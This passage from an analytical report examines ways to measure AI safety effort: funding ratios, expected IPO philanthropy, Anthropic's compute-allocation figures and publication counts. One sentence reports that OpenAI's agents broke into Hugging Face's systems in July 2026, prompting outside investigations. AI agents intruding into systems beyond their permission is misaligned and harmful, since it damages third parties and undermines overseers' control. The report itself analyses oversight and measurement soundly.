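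The best-known recent comparison leaves out the companies' safety teams. Air Street Press wrote in October 2025 that the eleven major American safety organisations would spend $133 million that year, less than the leading AI companies "burn in a day". That post summarised Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025), and a directory entry for the report states more clearly that the comparison is with the companies' collective spending.

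Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, or $93 million a day, based on a leaked financial statement that the Financial Times verified. Anthropic's $9.7 billion adds $27 million a day, for a total of $120 million. The comparison therefore holds once Google, Meta or xAI is included, but not for either company alone. It is weaker if "burn" has its usual meaning of money lost, because OpenAI's operating loss and Anthropic's projected loss together came to about $72 million a day.

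Campaigners also say that the world spends 100 times or 10,000 times as much on making AI more powerful as on making it safe, often without explaining what they have counted. Real figures can produce both ratios, and much lower ones too. Each row of this table changes one side or both:

| What one counts | AI spending | Safety spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies' long-term compute plans against eleven American nonprofits | $1.3 trillion | $133 million | 9,800 to 1 |
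| OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs in 2025 instead of the plans | $43.7 billion | $133 million | 330 to 1 |
| Donors worldwide instead of the eleven nonprofits | $43.7 billion | $550 million | 79 to 1 |
| The same without compute for customers | $31.5 billion | $550 million | 57 to 1 |
| The same with the companies' own safety work moved to the safety side | $29.6 billion | $2.4 billion | 12 to 1 |

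The $1.3 trillion in the first row consists of $500 billion for Stargate, a data-centre project for OpenAI, and the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has promised its compute suppliers. Both sums cover many years, while the $133 million covers one. This mismatch accounts for most of the difference between the ratios of 10,000 to 1 and 100 to 1.

The last two rows depend on the assumptions that OpenAI's compute for customers is 28% of its costs, the same share as Anthropic's, and that in-house safety work is 6% of what remains at both companies. More than three-quarters of the $2.4 billion is therefore assumed, and the ratio would be about 26 to 1 if the true safety share were 2%. The $29.6 billion also includes spending on sales staff, lawyers and rent, which isn't capabilities research.

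A critic of the companies could fairly prefer the third row, because in-house safety teams answer to the managers whose products they test, so outside funding has separate value. But people should describe that row as a ratio of outside scrutiny to company spending. The last row comes closest to the right comparison between safety and capabilities research, even though its figures are the least reliable.

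### What a dollar leaves out

Even with both sides clearly defined, a dollar buys different amounts of research at different times and places. McAleese estimated that the full cost of a safety researcher at a company in 2023 was $300,000 to $600,000 a year. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to ask for larger compute budgets, and for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. If an organisation's grant grows by half and it spends the increase on matching rival offers, it may keep some researchers who would have left, but it has no more researchers than before.

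The price of using AI is falling. Air Street Press calculated in 2025 that the capability a customer gets per dollar was doubling every 3.4 months for Google's models and every 5.8 months for OpenAI's. At the slower rate, a dollar would buy almost eighteen times as much after two years. A safety group that mostly runs experiments on existing models could therefore do far more on a flat budget, while a group that mostly pays salaries could do less if salaries rise.

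Yearly grant totals can also misstate how much was spent that year. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million to cover five years, but a chart of grants by year counts all of it in 2021. McAleese credits the FTX Future Fund with about $32 million for AI safety between February and August 2022, but its parent company went bankrupt that November and he warned that the fund may not have paid all of those grants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021. An estimate of $30 million a year, posted with McAleese's overview, is based on the assumptions that the institute could sell the cryptocurrency for about half that value and would spread the proceeds over ten years.

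Announcements also inflate the companies' side, and accounts of Anthropic's plans differ. The headline figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) is far below the roughly $800 billion in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article on the same filing. Either figure would be far larger than Anthropic's 2025 compute spending. Safety's share of the total could differ by 40% depending on which figure a writer used, even if the work being measured were the same.

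A company's losses are an even worse measure of its spending. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company became more valuable. Its operating costs were about $17 billion, a little over half of which went to compute and infrastructure. Dividing safety spending by the net loss instead of operating costs would give a safety share less than a quarter of the correct one.

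The totals also miss some support that isn't given as money. Cloud providers donate computing time, and AI developers let outside researchers use their models for free. A nonprofit that receives a million dollars' worth of compute may record nothing, because it received no money. If it does record the gift, it will probably use the list price, which can be well above what the compute cost the donor.

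### Money from the share offerings

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company plans to put another 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Many employees also own shares and may give some away.

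The most widely repeated forecast is from Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 she estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounds to $40 billion and compares with four or five Gates Foundations.

This money is for all causes, including global health and animal welfare, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. If safety received 5%, that would be about $1.9 billion a year, enough to double what donors were expected to give in 2026. Coefficient is devoting about half of its 2026 giving to AI safety, and if the new donors did the same, safety would get more than $18 billion a year. On the Public Benefit Fund, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips,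 2026) reports that Anthropic ruled out lobbying and political donations but shared little about which issues the fund would support.

The first payments will also come later than the forecasts implied. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and by late October investors didn't expect OpenAI to go public before 2027. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that the new donors, much like earlier ones, will pay out close to the legal minimum, which for American private foundations is about 5% of assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion a year for all causes.

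Safety organisations might not be able to use a sudden increase in funding well. At McAleese's highest cost per researcher, the $1.8 billion expected from donors in 2026 would fund 3,000 people for a year. He counted only 1,100 in the whole field in September 2025, and companies employed some of them. Much of the money must therefore be for later years, compute, training, or organisations that have yet to hire anyone.

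The people who choose the grants are scarce too. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, puts their number at 30 to 60 worldwide. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its growth, and it has shortened its investigations in response. Twelve days after first discussing an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, it approved an initial $10 million for the project. Such speed helps if powerful AI is only a few years away, but it leaves less time to find out that a plan is poor.

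More grantmakers may not be enough. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in an online comment before the present boom that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its funding. But he also wrote that when his colleagues looked for excellent projects they had missed, they found surprisingly few that were ready to start. Coefficient now reports the opposite problem, with more promising projects than people to carry them out. The magazine Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, opens by asking whether, across all causes, there are enough capable people to run what the money would pay for. The introduction also asks whether the magazine's editors and their peers worry too much about finding such people. The editors thought that the technology industry had a mixed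 record, especially with windfalls.

Coefficient proposes expanding the field before the money comes. It argues that a dollar today is worth more to organisations than a dollar in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. This is a good reason to spend early, and also a reason to expect the first large sums from the share offerings to achieve less per dollar than today's grants.

The new money would also make outside scrutiny of AI companies depend on their share prices. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in two organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such funding depends on how investors value the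 companies under scrutiny. A fall in AI shares would shrink the donations, perhaps just when an accident had made independent investigators more necessary. Safety groups could reduce that risk by asking donors to sell their shares early and commit cash for several years.

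## Company records of how compute is used

AI companies keep detailed records of their compute. Anthropic's 6% safety share for one week in July 2026 is a more direct measurement than outsiders can make from team pages or grants, but a different counting rule could have produced a much higher figure.

### Why compute is easier to check than effort

Experiments leave a record that a researcher's thinking does not, because the software that allocates a company's chips has to track who is using them and for how long. Dean and Larsen describe how a company could turn these logs into a public breakdown of its compute use. Each research job would have an entry listing its GPU-hours, owner, chip type, dates, code and datasets, with a link to any AI agent that started it. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then label the job as capabilities or non-capabilities.

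They illustrate the result with an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 19% for customers. Another 2% serves customers whose conversations the company later trains on, and 4% runs classifiers that check for misuse. The last 7% is idle because the chips are spares, out of service or too new to be in use. Even calculating a simple safety share requires deciding whether to include the idle chips in the total.

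Compute is also scarce, so giving it to one team usually means refusing it to another. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of its competitor xAI's data centres, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. When a company this short of chips assigns some to safety, it gives up sales or capabilities research, so the decision is better evidence of its priorities than a public statement.

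Anthropic also chose to measure compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Chips fill buildings and draw electricity, so outsiders can estimate a company's total compute without its help. It is much harder for them to check how the company divides it. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research. A training run that makes a model more honest may look the same to a cloud provider as one that makes it better at coding.

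### How much compute the leading developers use

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from this capacity by assuming that OpenAI's new chips each year matched Nvidia's sales mix. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and surrounding equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million of them. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has two and a half times the H100's theoretical speed. Allowing for the mix of old and new chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

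Epoch AI checked this power-based estimate against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, which implies 1.64 million. The two methods use different data, so their agreement supports the estimate. Their results differ more for the end of 2024, when the power figures imply 384,000 and the spending figures imply 506,000.

For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so the memo is not a neutral source, and Epoch AI allows for a larger error. By the memo's figure, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less because it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google. Even so, it probably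 had more than a million H100-equivalents, since one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000.

This table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers with the most compute. The figures for DeepMind and Meta rely on Epoch's guesses about each one's share of its parent company's chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
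| Anthropic | More than 1 million | OpenAI's memo and the size of Amazon's campus |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Size of its data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | A guess that it uses slightly under half of Google's chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 1 million | A guess that it uses about half of Meta's chips |

Google and Meta also use their chips for tasks such as recommending content and choosing advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the time, assuming new chips take three months to install. The five developers together probably used less than half of them.

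The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic aren't fully comparable. OpenAI's figure probably omits the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, which could increase the figure by as much as 25%. Anthropic's figure includes similar chips at its cloud partners because Anthropic pays for them. Including such chips lowers safety's share of total compute, even though the developer may be unable to reassign them to research.

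### Most research compute goes to experiments

A final training run is the one that produces a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Over a year, they took 12.3% of the $216 million spent by Z.ai and 22.6% of the $141 million spent by MiniMax. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

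For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu compared published R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released, allowing a delay of three months between spending and release. They calculated that cost with this formula:

cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A run that needs 10²⁵ calculations, on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, takes about 11 million GPU-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs $22 million. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for most kinds of training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Across those ranges, the same run costs between $12 million and $56 million.

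MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share would fall to about 12%. This figure is a lower bound because the R&D total would still include the research for those models.

Anthropic's recent models seem to fit the same pattern. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online forum post, cites a company statement that most of its frontier models have used no more than 10²⁶ calculations. A run of that size would cost about $225 million with the same chips, utilisation and price as in the example. If Anthropic spent $3.3 billion to $6 billion on R&D compute in the third quarter of 2026, as its total compute spending suggests, one such run would take 4% to 7% of that. Its largest models may have used more, because the statement covers only most of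 the models it released in 2026.

### Anthropic's figures for July 2026

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published its compute figures for 13 to 20 July. The overall safety share was about 6%, and IT之家 reports a safety share of about 12% within AI-driven R&D.

EconoTimes instead describes the 12% as the share of all R&D compute used by AI-driven R&D, which would mean it isn't a safety figure. IT之家's version is more likely to be right because the measurement was meant to show how Anthropic divides compute between safety and its other research.

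If so, the two percentages limit how much of the R&D compute was AI-driven. Safety received 12% of the AI-driven compute and 6% of all R&D compute. Safety compute within the AI-driven part can't exceed all safety compute, so that part was at most about half of R&D compute. If it was a fifth, safety received 12% of that fifth and 4.5% of the rest.

One possible explanation is that safety researchers rely on AI more than their colleagues do. Another is that capabilities researchers use much of their compute for large training runs that people still direct. Either would make safety's share higher within AI-driven R&D, but neither would mean that AI-driven safety research gets better results.

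Anthropic described its percentages as conservative because it did not count mixed-purpose work as safety and left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers. Dean and Larsen's rule is similar, and puts classifiers in a separate category.

A share of R&D compute can reasonably leave out classifiers, because they mostly check the use of finished products. But classifiers protect people from harm more directly than most research does, and they can use a lot of compute. In Dean and Larsen's invented company, non-capabilities research uses 4% of all compute, which is 5.9% of R&D compute. Adding the classifiers to both the safety compute and the total raises the 5.9% to 11%.

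### How mixed-purpose work changes the share

Suppose again that a company's safety share is 6% or 16%, depending on how it classifies mixed-purpose work. Of every 100 units of R&D compute, six go to work that serves only safety, ten to mixed-purpose work and 84 to work that serves only capabilities. The mixed-purpose part might include testing what a new model can do, which helps one team look for dangers and another decide what to improve. The company could also truthfully report shares between the two extremes:

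| Treatment of mixed-purpose work | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Count it all as capabilities | 6% |
| Leave it out of both safety and the total | 6.7% |
| Count half of it as safety | 11% |
| Count it all as safety | 16% |

The ten units are invented, and the true amount at Anthropic could be larger or smaller. The figures under the strictest and most generous rules differ by mixed-purpose work's share of R&D compute. A company with very little mixed-purpose work would report nearly the same figure under either rule.

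The rule also affects how the share changes over time. If mixed-purpose work grows from 10 units to 20 and pure capabilities research shrinks by the same amount, the strict share stays at 6% while the generous one rises from 16% to 26%. The same records would then support both a critic's claim that safety's share had not grown and the company's claim that it had grown by more than half.

Under the strict rule, a discovery alone can reduce the safety share. Suppose that two of the six safety units are used for research on detecting deception, and the researchers find that their method also makes models better at long tasks. The project now has a positive effect on capabilities, so the safety share falls from 6% to 4%, even though the team is doing the same work and its method is no worse at detecting deception.

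Westover and Sheffield, who want to limit capabilities compute, also consider it unimportant how a company classifies activities that use very little compute. That makes sense for a limit, since small jobs would barely affect it. It works less well for measuring safety effort, because a researcher can learn a good deal from work that uses little compute, such as reading a model's answers or testing a few prompts. As with staff counts, listing mixed-purpose work separately would help with both limiting capabilities compute and measuring safety effort.

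### How compute can understate or overstate effort

Safety research may need less compute than frontier training, as Anthropic cautions, but final training runs explain little of why safety's share is only 6%. If a final run takes a tenth of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, excluding it raises safety's share to 6.7%. If it takes 22.6%, as at MiniMax, the share rises to 7.8%. Most of the gap must come from the rest of capabilities research, where experiments may be larger, teams bigger or chips easier to get.

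Final runs could affect a one-week figure more. Suppose a run takes a tenth of a year's R&D compute and lasts ten weeks, so it occupies about half of the company's research chips during that time. If the company makes room by cutting all other research equally, a safety team that normally gets 6% will get about 3% until the run ends. Anthropic's figure for one week in July doesn't show whether 6% is typical, or whether the share is rising or falling.

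Changes in efficiency complicate the comparison even over longer periods. If safety researchers learn to run the same experiments on half as many chips and the company gives the rest to capabilities research, safety's share falls from 6% to 3% even though the safety team is doing as much research as before. The share would also rise if the team began to waste compute.

The amount of computation in a GPU-hour also depends on how busy the chip is. Denain and Wu note that research experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between experiments. If safety's 6% of GPU-hours ran at 15% utilisation and everything else ran at 30%, safety work would account for only about 3% of the computation.

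A small share of Anthropic's compute can still be a large amount. The company spent an estimated $200 million to $360 million on safety compute in the third quarter of 2026, which is comparable to what Z.ai spent on all its R&D compute in the year to June 2025.

### Compute outside paying customers

The 6% covers only R&D, so it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's total compute goes to safety. Gan helps fill this gap by estimating from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

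The 73% can't be treated as R&D's share, because compute that doesn't serve paying customers can also include the company's use of its own models for ordinary business, and perhaps compute used to serve people who use Claude for free. This may be why the figure is higher than the roughly 60% of Anthropic's compute costs that went to R&D in 2025, even though a growing number of customers would normally push R&D's share down.

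Assuming the week in July was typical, safety accounted for about 4.4% of all Anthropic's compute spending if R&D made up the whole 73%, or about 2.2% if R&D made up only half of it. Both figures are based on the strict rule for mixed-purpose work and would be higher if Anthropic included the safety classifiers.

Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use. Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so it could give safety much more compute without taking any from them. In the same filing, however, Anthropic warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that is poorly suited to the new ones.

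### What other developers have disclosed

OpenAI has published a good deal about its total compute, including the power figures, and about its research. Its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's figures, describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, contribute code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures.

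In August 2026 OpenAI also reported that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This percentage is relative to the compute used by whatever is monitored, so it is not safety's share of total compute. If the monitoring covered all of a company's R&D compute, every 100 units of research would need another 20 for monitoring, which would be 16.7% of the new total. If it covered only agents that used ten of the 100 units, it would add two units, or about 2% of the new total.

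Like Anthropic's classifiers, monitoring is a safeguard rather than research, so it counts as safety effort only if safeguards do. The 20% is separate from the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised to alignment research in 2023.

Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies that use its Gemini models. Like OpenAI's figures for its total compute, this figure helps outsiders estimate how much research a company can do, but it doesn't show how much of that research concerns safety.

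Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and acknowledges that comparing companies would require a common method and independent verification. It plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its systems and data so that they can monitor the figures. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report also describe about 30 of the company's non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. Readers could then judge whether the company should have counted any of them as capabilities work.

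## Publication counts used to infer effort

AI companies mostly keep their staff and compute figures secret, but their papers are dated and list their authors, and anyone can collect them years later. Language models have also made it easier to sort thousands of papers by topic. Several groups have therefore measured safety's share of published research, which can roughly indicate its share of effort.

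This method estimates the effort that went into research from the papers that came out of it. The number of published safety papers depends on how much work the researchers do, how many papers that work yields and what fraction of them the employer releases. Safety's share of published papers matches its share of effort only if safety and capabilities research yield the same number of papers per unit of effort and employers release the same fraction of both.

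### Safety's share of all AI articles

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its latest edition covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the world total, which implies a total of about 56,000. For AI as a whole, it lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 1.84 million. Safety articles are therefore about 3% of all AI articles.

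Safety articles made up about 2% of AI research in both earlier editions, ETO's *The state of global AI research* (covering 2017 to 2022) and *Still a drop in the bucket* (covering 2018 to 2023). The number of safety articles a year roughly quadrupled over each period, but AI research as a whole was growing too. The apparent rise to 3% may be partly due to rounding and to changes in the underlying database, which ETO describes in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

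ETO defines safety research as work to make AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. ETO staff labeled a sample of articles, wrote keyword rules, and kept the rules for which at least 74% of the flagged articles were about safety. ETO then trained a classifier on the rules' labels. The definition includes bias and explainability, so a paper on why a credit-scoring model rejected an applicant counts as much as one on whether a frontier model deceives its developers.

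The 3% is also weak evidence about the companies that build the most powerful models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025 but only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. In ETO's data, safety makes up 9% of IBM's AI articles and 7% of Microsoft's. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the ten companies with the most safety articles, although the tenth, Baidu, has only 76.

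A narrower definition of safety can still give a higher share if the set of papers it is measured against is also narrower. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model put fairness, reliability and explainability in separate categories and classified 4.2% of the papers as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

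Much of this growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the researchers' list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. A headcount of safety organisations would miss most of the people who wrote the other 804. Conference counts also miss much of the specialists' work. The conferences accepted only nine papers on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that its developers can't trust. The researchers caution that a large part of safety work appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts.

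### Safety papers from three companies

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*). It checked the companies' websites and searched arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication, for titles containing certain safety terms. A paper from arXiv qualified only if its first author worked at one of the companies.

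Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers and sorted them by topic. Human feedback, which covers better ways to train models on people's judgements, accounted for 31 papers, and interpretability for 19. Only one paper was about deliberately building small models with dangerous traits to study them, and none was about control. They wanted to show governments and donors which topics the companies might neglect. They didn't count capabilities papers, so their data can't be used to calculate safety's share of research.

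The total depended heavily on the search. IAPS first reported 61 papers because faulty code had excluded some relevant ones, and fixing the code raised the count by almost a third. In *IAPS*, a forum post about the mapping, Stein-Perlman (2024) called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. A member of DeepMind's interpretability team estimated in the comments that the search had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability papers. One of the IAPS researchers replied that the missing papers had no search term in their titles and were not linked on DeepMind's website. Adding them afterwards would have treated the companies inconsistently.

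*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a later count, did include other research. It examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half a paper, which avoids giving it full credit for work it shared with a university.

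### Trends at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) tried to measure how safety's share of research had changed at three companies. It used 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. From the titles alone, a Google language model estimated how likely each publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company showing how likely a publication was to be about safety at each date.

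The study charts the estimated shares and describes their direction in the text, without giving percentages. Anthropic's share fell clearly, OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. The 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did, so the ranking is less certain than the trends. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

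The author also offered a more innocent explanation for Anthropic's decline, which is that its safety effort may have held steady while the teams behind products such as Claude Code, its coding agent, began to publish more. A reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment site that the study did not cover. The reader's incomplete list had 15 posts, compared with the 86 in the study. If Anthropic's researchers increasingly used that site, the main blog's safety share would fall even if they were writing as much as before. The author agreed to include the site in a second version.

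### Selective publication

Readers' more basic objection was that companies publish much of their safety research but keep private most of the work that improves their leading models, so safety's share of publications overstates its share of the effort. Delaney and colleagues write that a company might withhold research because it could help competitors, foreign governments or people trying to get around a model's safeguards. The concern about competitors applies most strongly to capabilities research.

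The January study's author asked whether filtering out research unrelated to language models would solve the problem. The author, who had not worked at an AI company, had expected successful capabilities results to appear eventually, perhaps six months late. The reader who had objected replied that companies rarely share such results at all, and that only private data could settle the question.

The evidence supports the objection. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training data for several of their largest models. Industry's share of notable models kept growing, but it produced only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. A six-month delay could not explain that drop.

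The invented company from the first section, with 150 safety researchers (15% of the total) and 850 capabilities researchers, shows how large the bias can be. Suppose each researcher finishes one project a year, and the company publishes 80% of its safety projects but only 10% of its capabilities projects. Outsiders see 120 safety papers and 85 capabilities papers, and conclude that 59% of the company's research is about safety.

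In general, if *s* is safety's true share, *p* the fraction of safety work the company publishes and *q* the fraction of capabilities work it publishes, then

published safety share = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

The ratio of safety to capabilities papers is the true ratio of projects multiplied by *p*/*q*, which is 8 in this example. An outsider who knew *p*/*q* could divide by it to recover the 15%, but companies don't publish *p*/*q* either.

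Changes in secrecy can also create a trend where none exists. In this table the company always publishes 120 safety papers:

| Capabilities work published | Capabilities papers | Safety's share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 680 | 15% |
| 40% | 340 | 26% |
| 20% | 170 | 41% |
| 10% | 85 | 59% |
| 5% | about 43 | 74% |

A company that moved down the table year by year would appear to be shifting its effort towards safety, even though nobody there had changed jobs. Something like this may have happened at DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues found signs that AI publishing fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind, and cite a report that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If it held back mainly capabilities work, that could explain the slight rise in its safety share.

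Moving up the table would produce the opposite trend. If the invented company's product teams started publishing 30% of capabilities work instead of 10%, safety's share of papers would fall from 59% to 32%. This example illustrates the author's innocent explanation of Anthropic's decline.

Companies withhold safety research too. Safety researchers at DeepMind told the author that they found it harder than people elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish. DeepMind also publishes much scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research. If the invented company had a separate science division that published 160 papers a year, safety's published share would drop from 59% to 33%. The published share is therefore weak evidence of whether a company neglects safety.

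### What counts as one publication

Titles are a poor guide to content. Delaney and colleagues' search missed "Melting Pot 2.0", a DeepMind paper on testing how AI agents cooperate, partly because nothing in its title suggests safety. The language model in the January study could miss papers for the same reason, and rounding its probabilities loses more information. If it gave each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, the expected number of safety papers would be about four, but the rounded count would be zero. This affects mixed-purpose work most, since its titles are likely to get middling probabilities. Reading abstracts helps, but the researchers in the conference study, which used them, still found the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics fuzzy.

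The three companies' lists also contain different kinds of publication. DeepMind's index, which may include any paper its researchers write, has about 78 papers a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's blogs, which contain only what each company chooses to promote, have about six and 17 posts a year, respectively. The author thought DeepMind's share probably came closest to how its researchers spend their time, and that OpenAI was more selective than Anthropic about what it posted. Because OpenAI has about six posts a year, relabeling one changes its share for that year by about 17 percentage points before smoothing.

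Companies also decide what to call a paper. Delaney and colleagues counted "Circuit Updates", a collection of interpretability results, because Anthropic called it a paper on its website, but they left out similar blog posts by DeepMind's interpretability team. Companies have some incentive to publish many small papers instead of a few large ones, since Google (2025) lists more than 300 papers on responsibility and safety among the outcomes of its responsible-AI work.

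The January study describes the equal weight it gives every publication as its biggest fault. One paper may take one person a week and another may take five people two years, which is about 500 times as much work. If the first is about safety and the second about capabilities, a count puts safety's share at half, when its share of the work is about 0.2%. Strauss and colleagues' method of dividing credit among authors' employers doesn't solve this, because a paper whose authors all work at the same company still counts as one.

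Weighting papers by citations measures influence instead of effort, and leaving out one paper can distort the result. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations, but their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000. That paper describes how to train models to follow instructions using human feedback, a technique that began as safety research and made chatbots far more useful.

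The January study's author recommended a different comparison, the Future of Life Institute's regular grading of AI companies. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic has the highest overall grade and leads in five of six areas, partly because of its technical research. The institute also surveys companies about their safety practices and teams, which publications can't show. But the grades don't measure how a company divides its effort, so Anthropic could keep its lead even if safety's share of its research were falling.

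## Counts of automated agents and the compute that runs them

Staff lists, payrolls and author lists count people, so they become a poorer measure of research effort as AI agents do more of the work. A company can increase its research labour by giving agents more chips, even while cutting staff.

Suppose the invented company with 1,000 researchers dismisses 500 of the 850 who work on capabilities, and spends the $500 million it saves each year on more agents for capabilities research. It still spends as much on capabilities as before, and if agents do more work per dollar than the people they replaced, its capabilities research has grown. But all 150 safety researchers keep their jobs, so safety's share of staff doubles from 15% to 30%, and anyone counting only people would conclude that the company had shifted towards safety.

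### Researchers, compute and the capital share

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Three measure inputs: the number of researchers, the distribution of compute among activities, and the capital share, which is compute's share of R&D spending.

If the number of researchers falls, a smaller group may be doing the same work with AI's help. A smaller staff also leaves fewer people to check the agents' work. Chan and colleagues would also like companies to report the researchers' seniority, their teams and how much their performance varies, using salaries, code contributions or compute budgets as rough guides. A widening gap in performance could mean that AI tools help skilled users much more than others.

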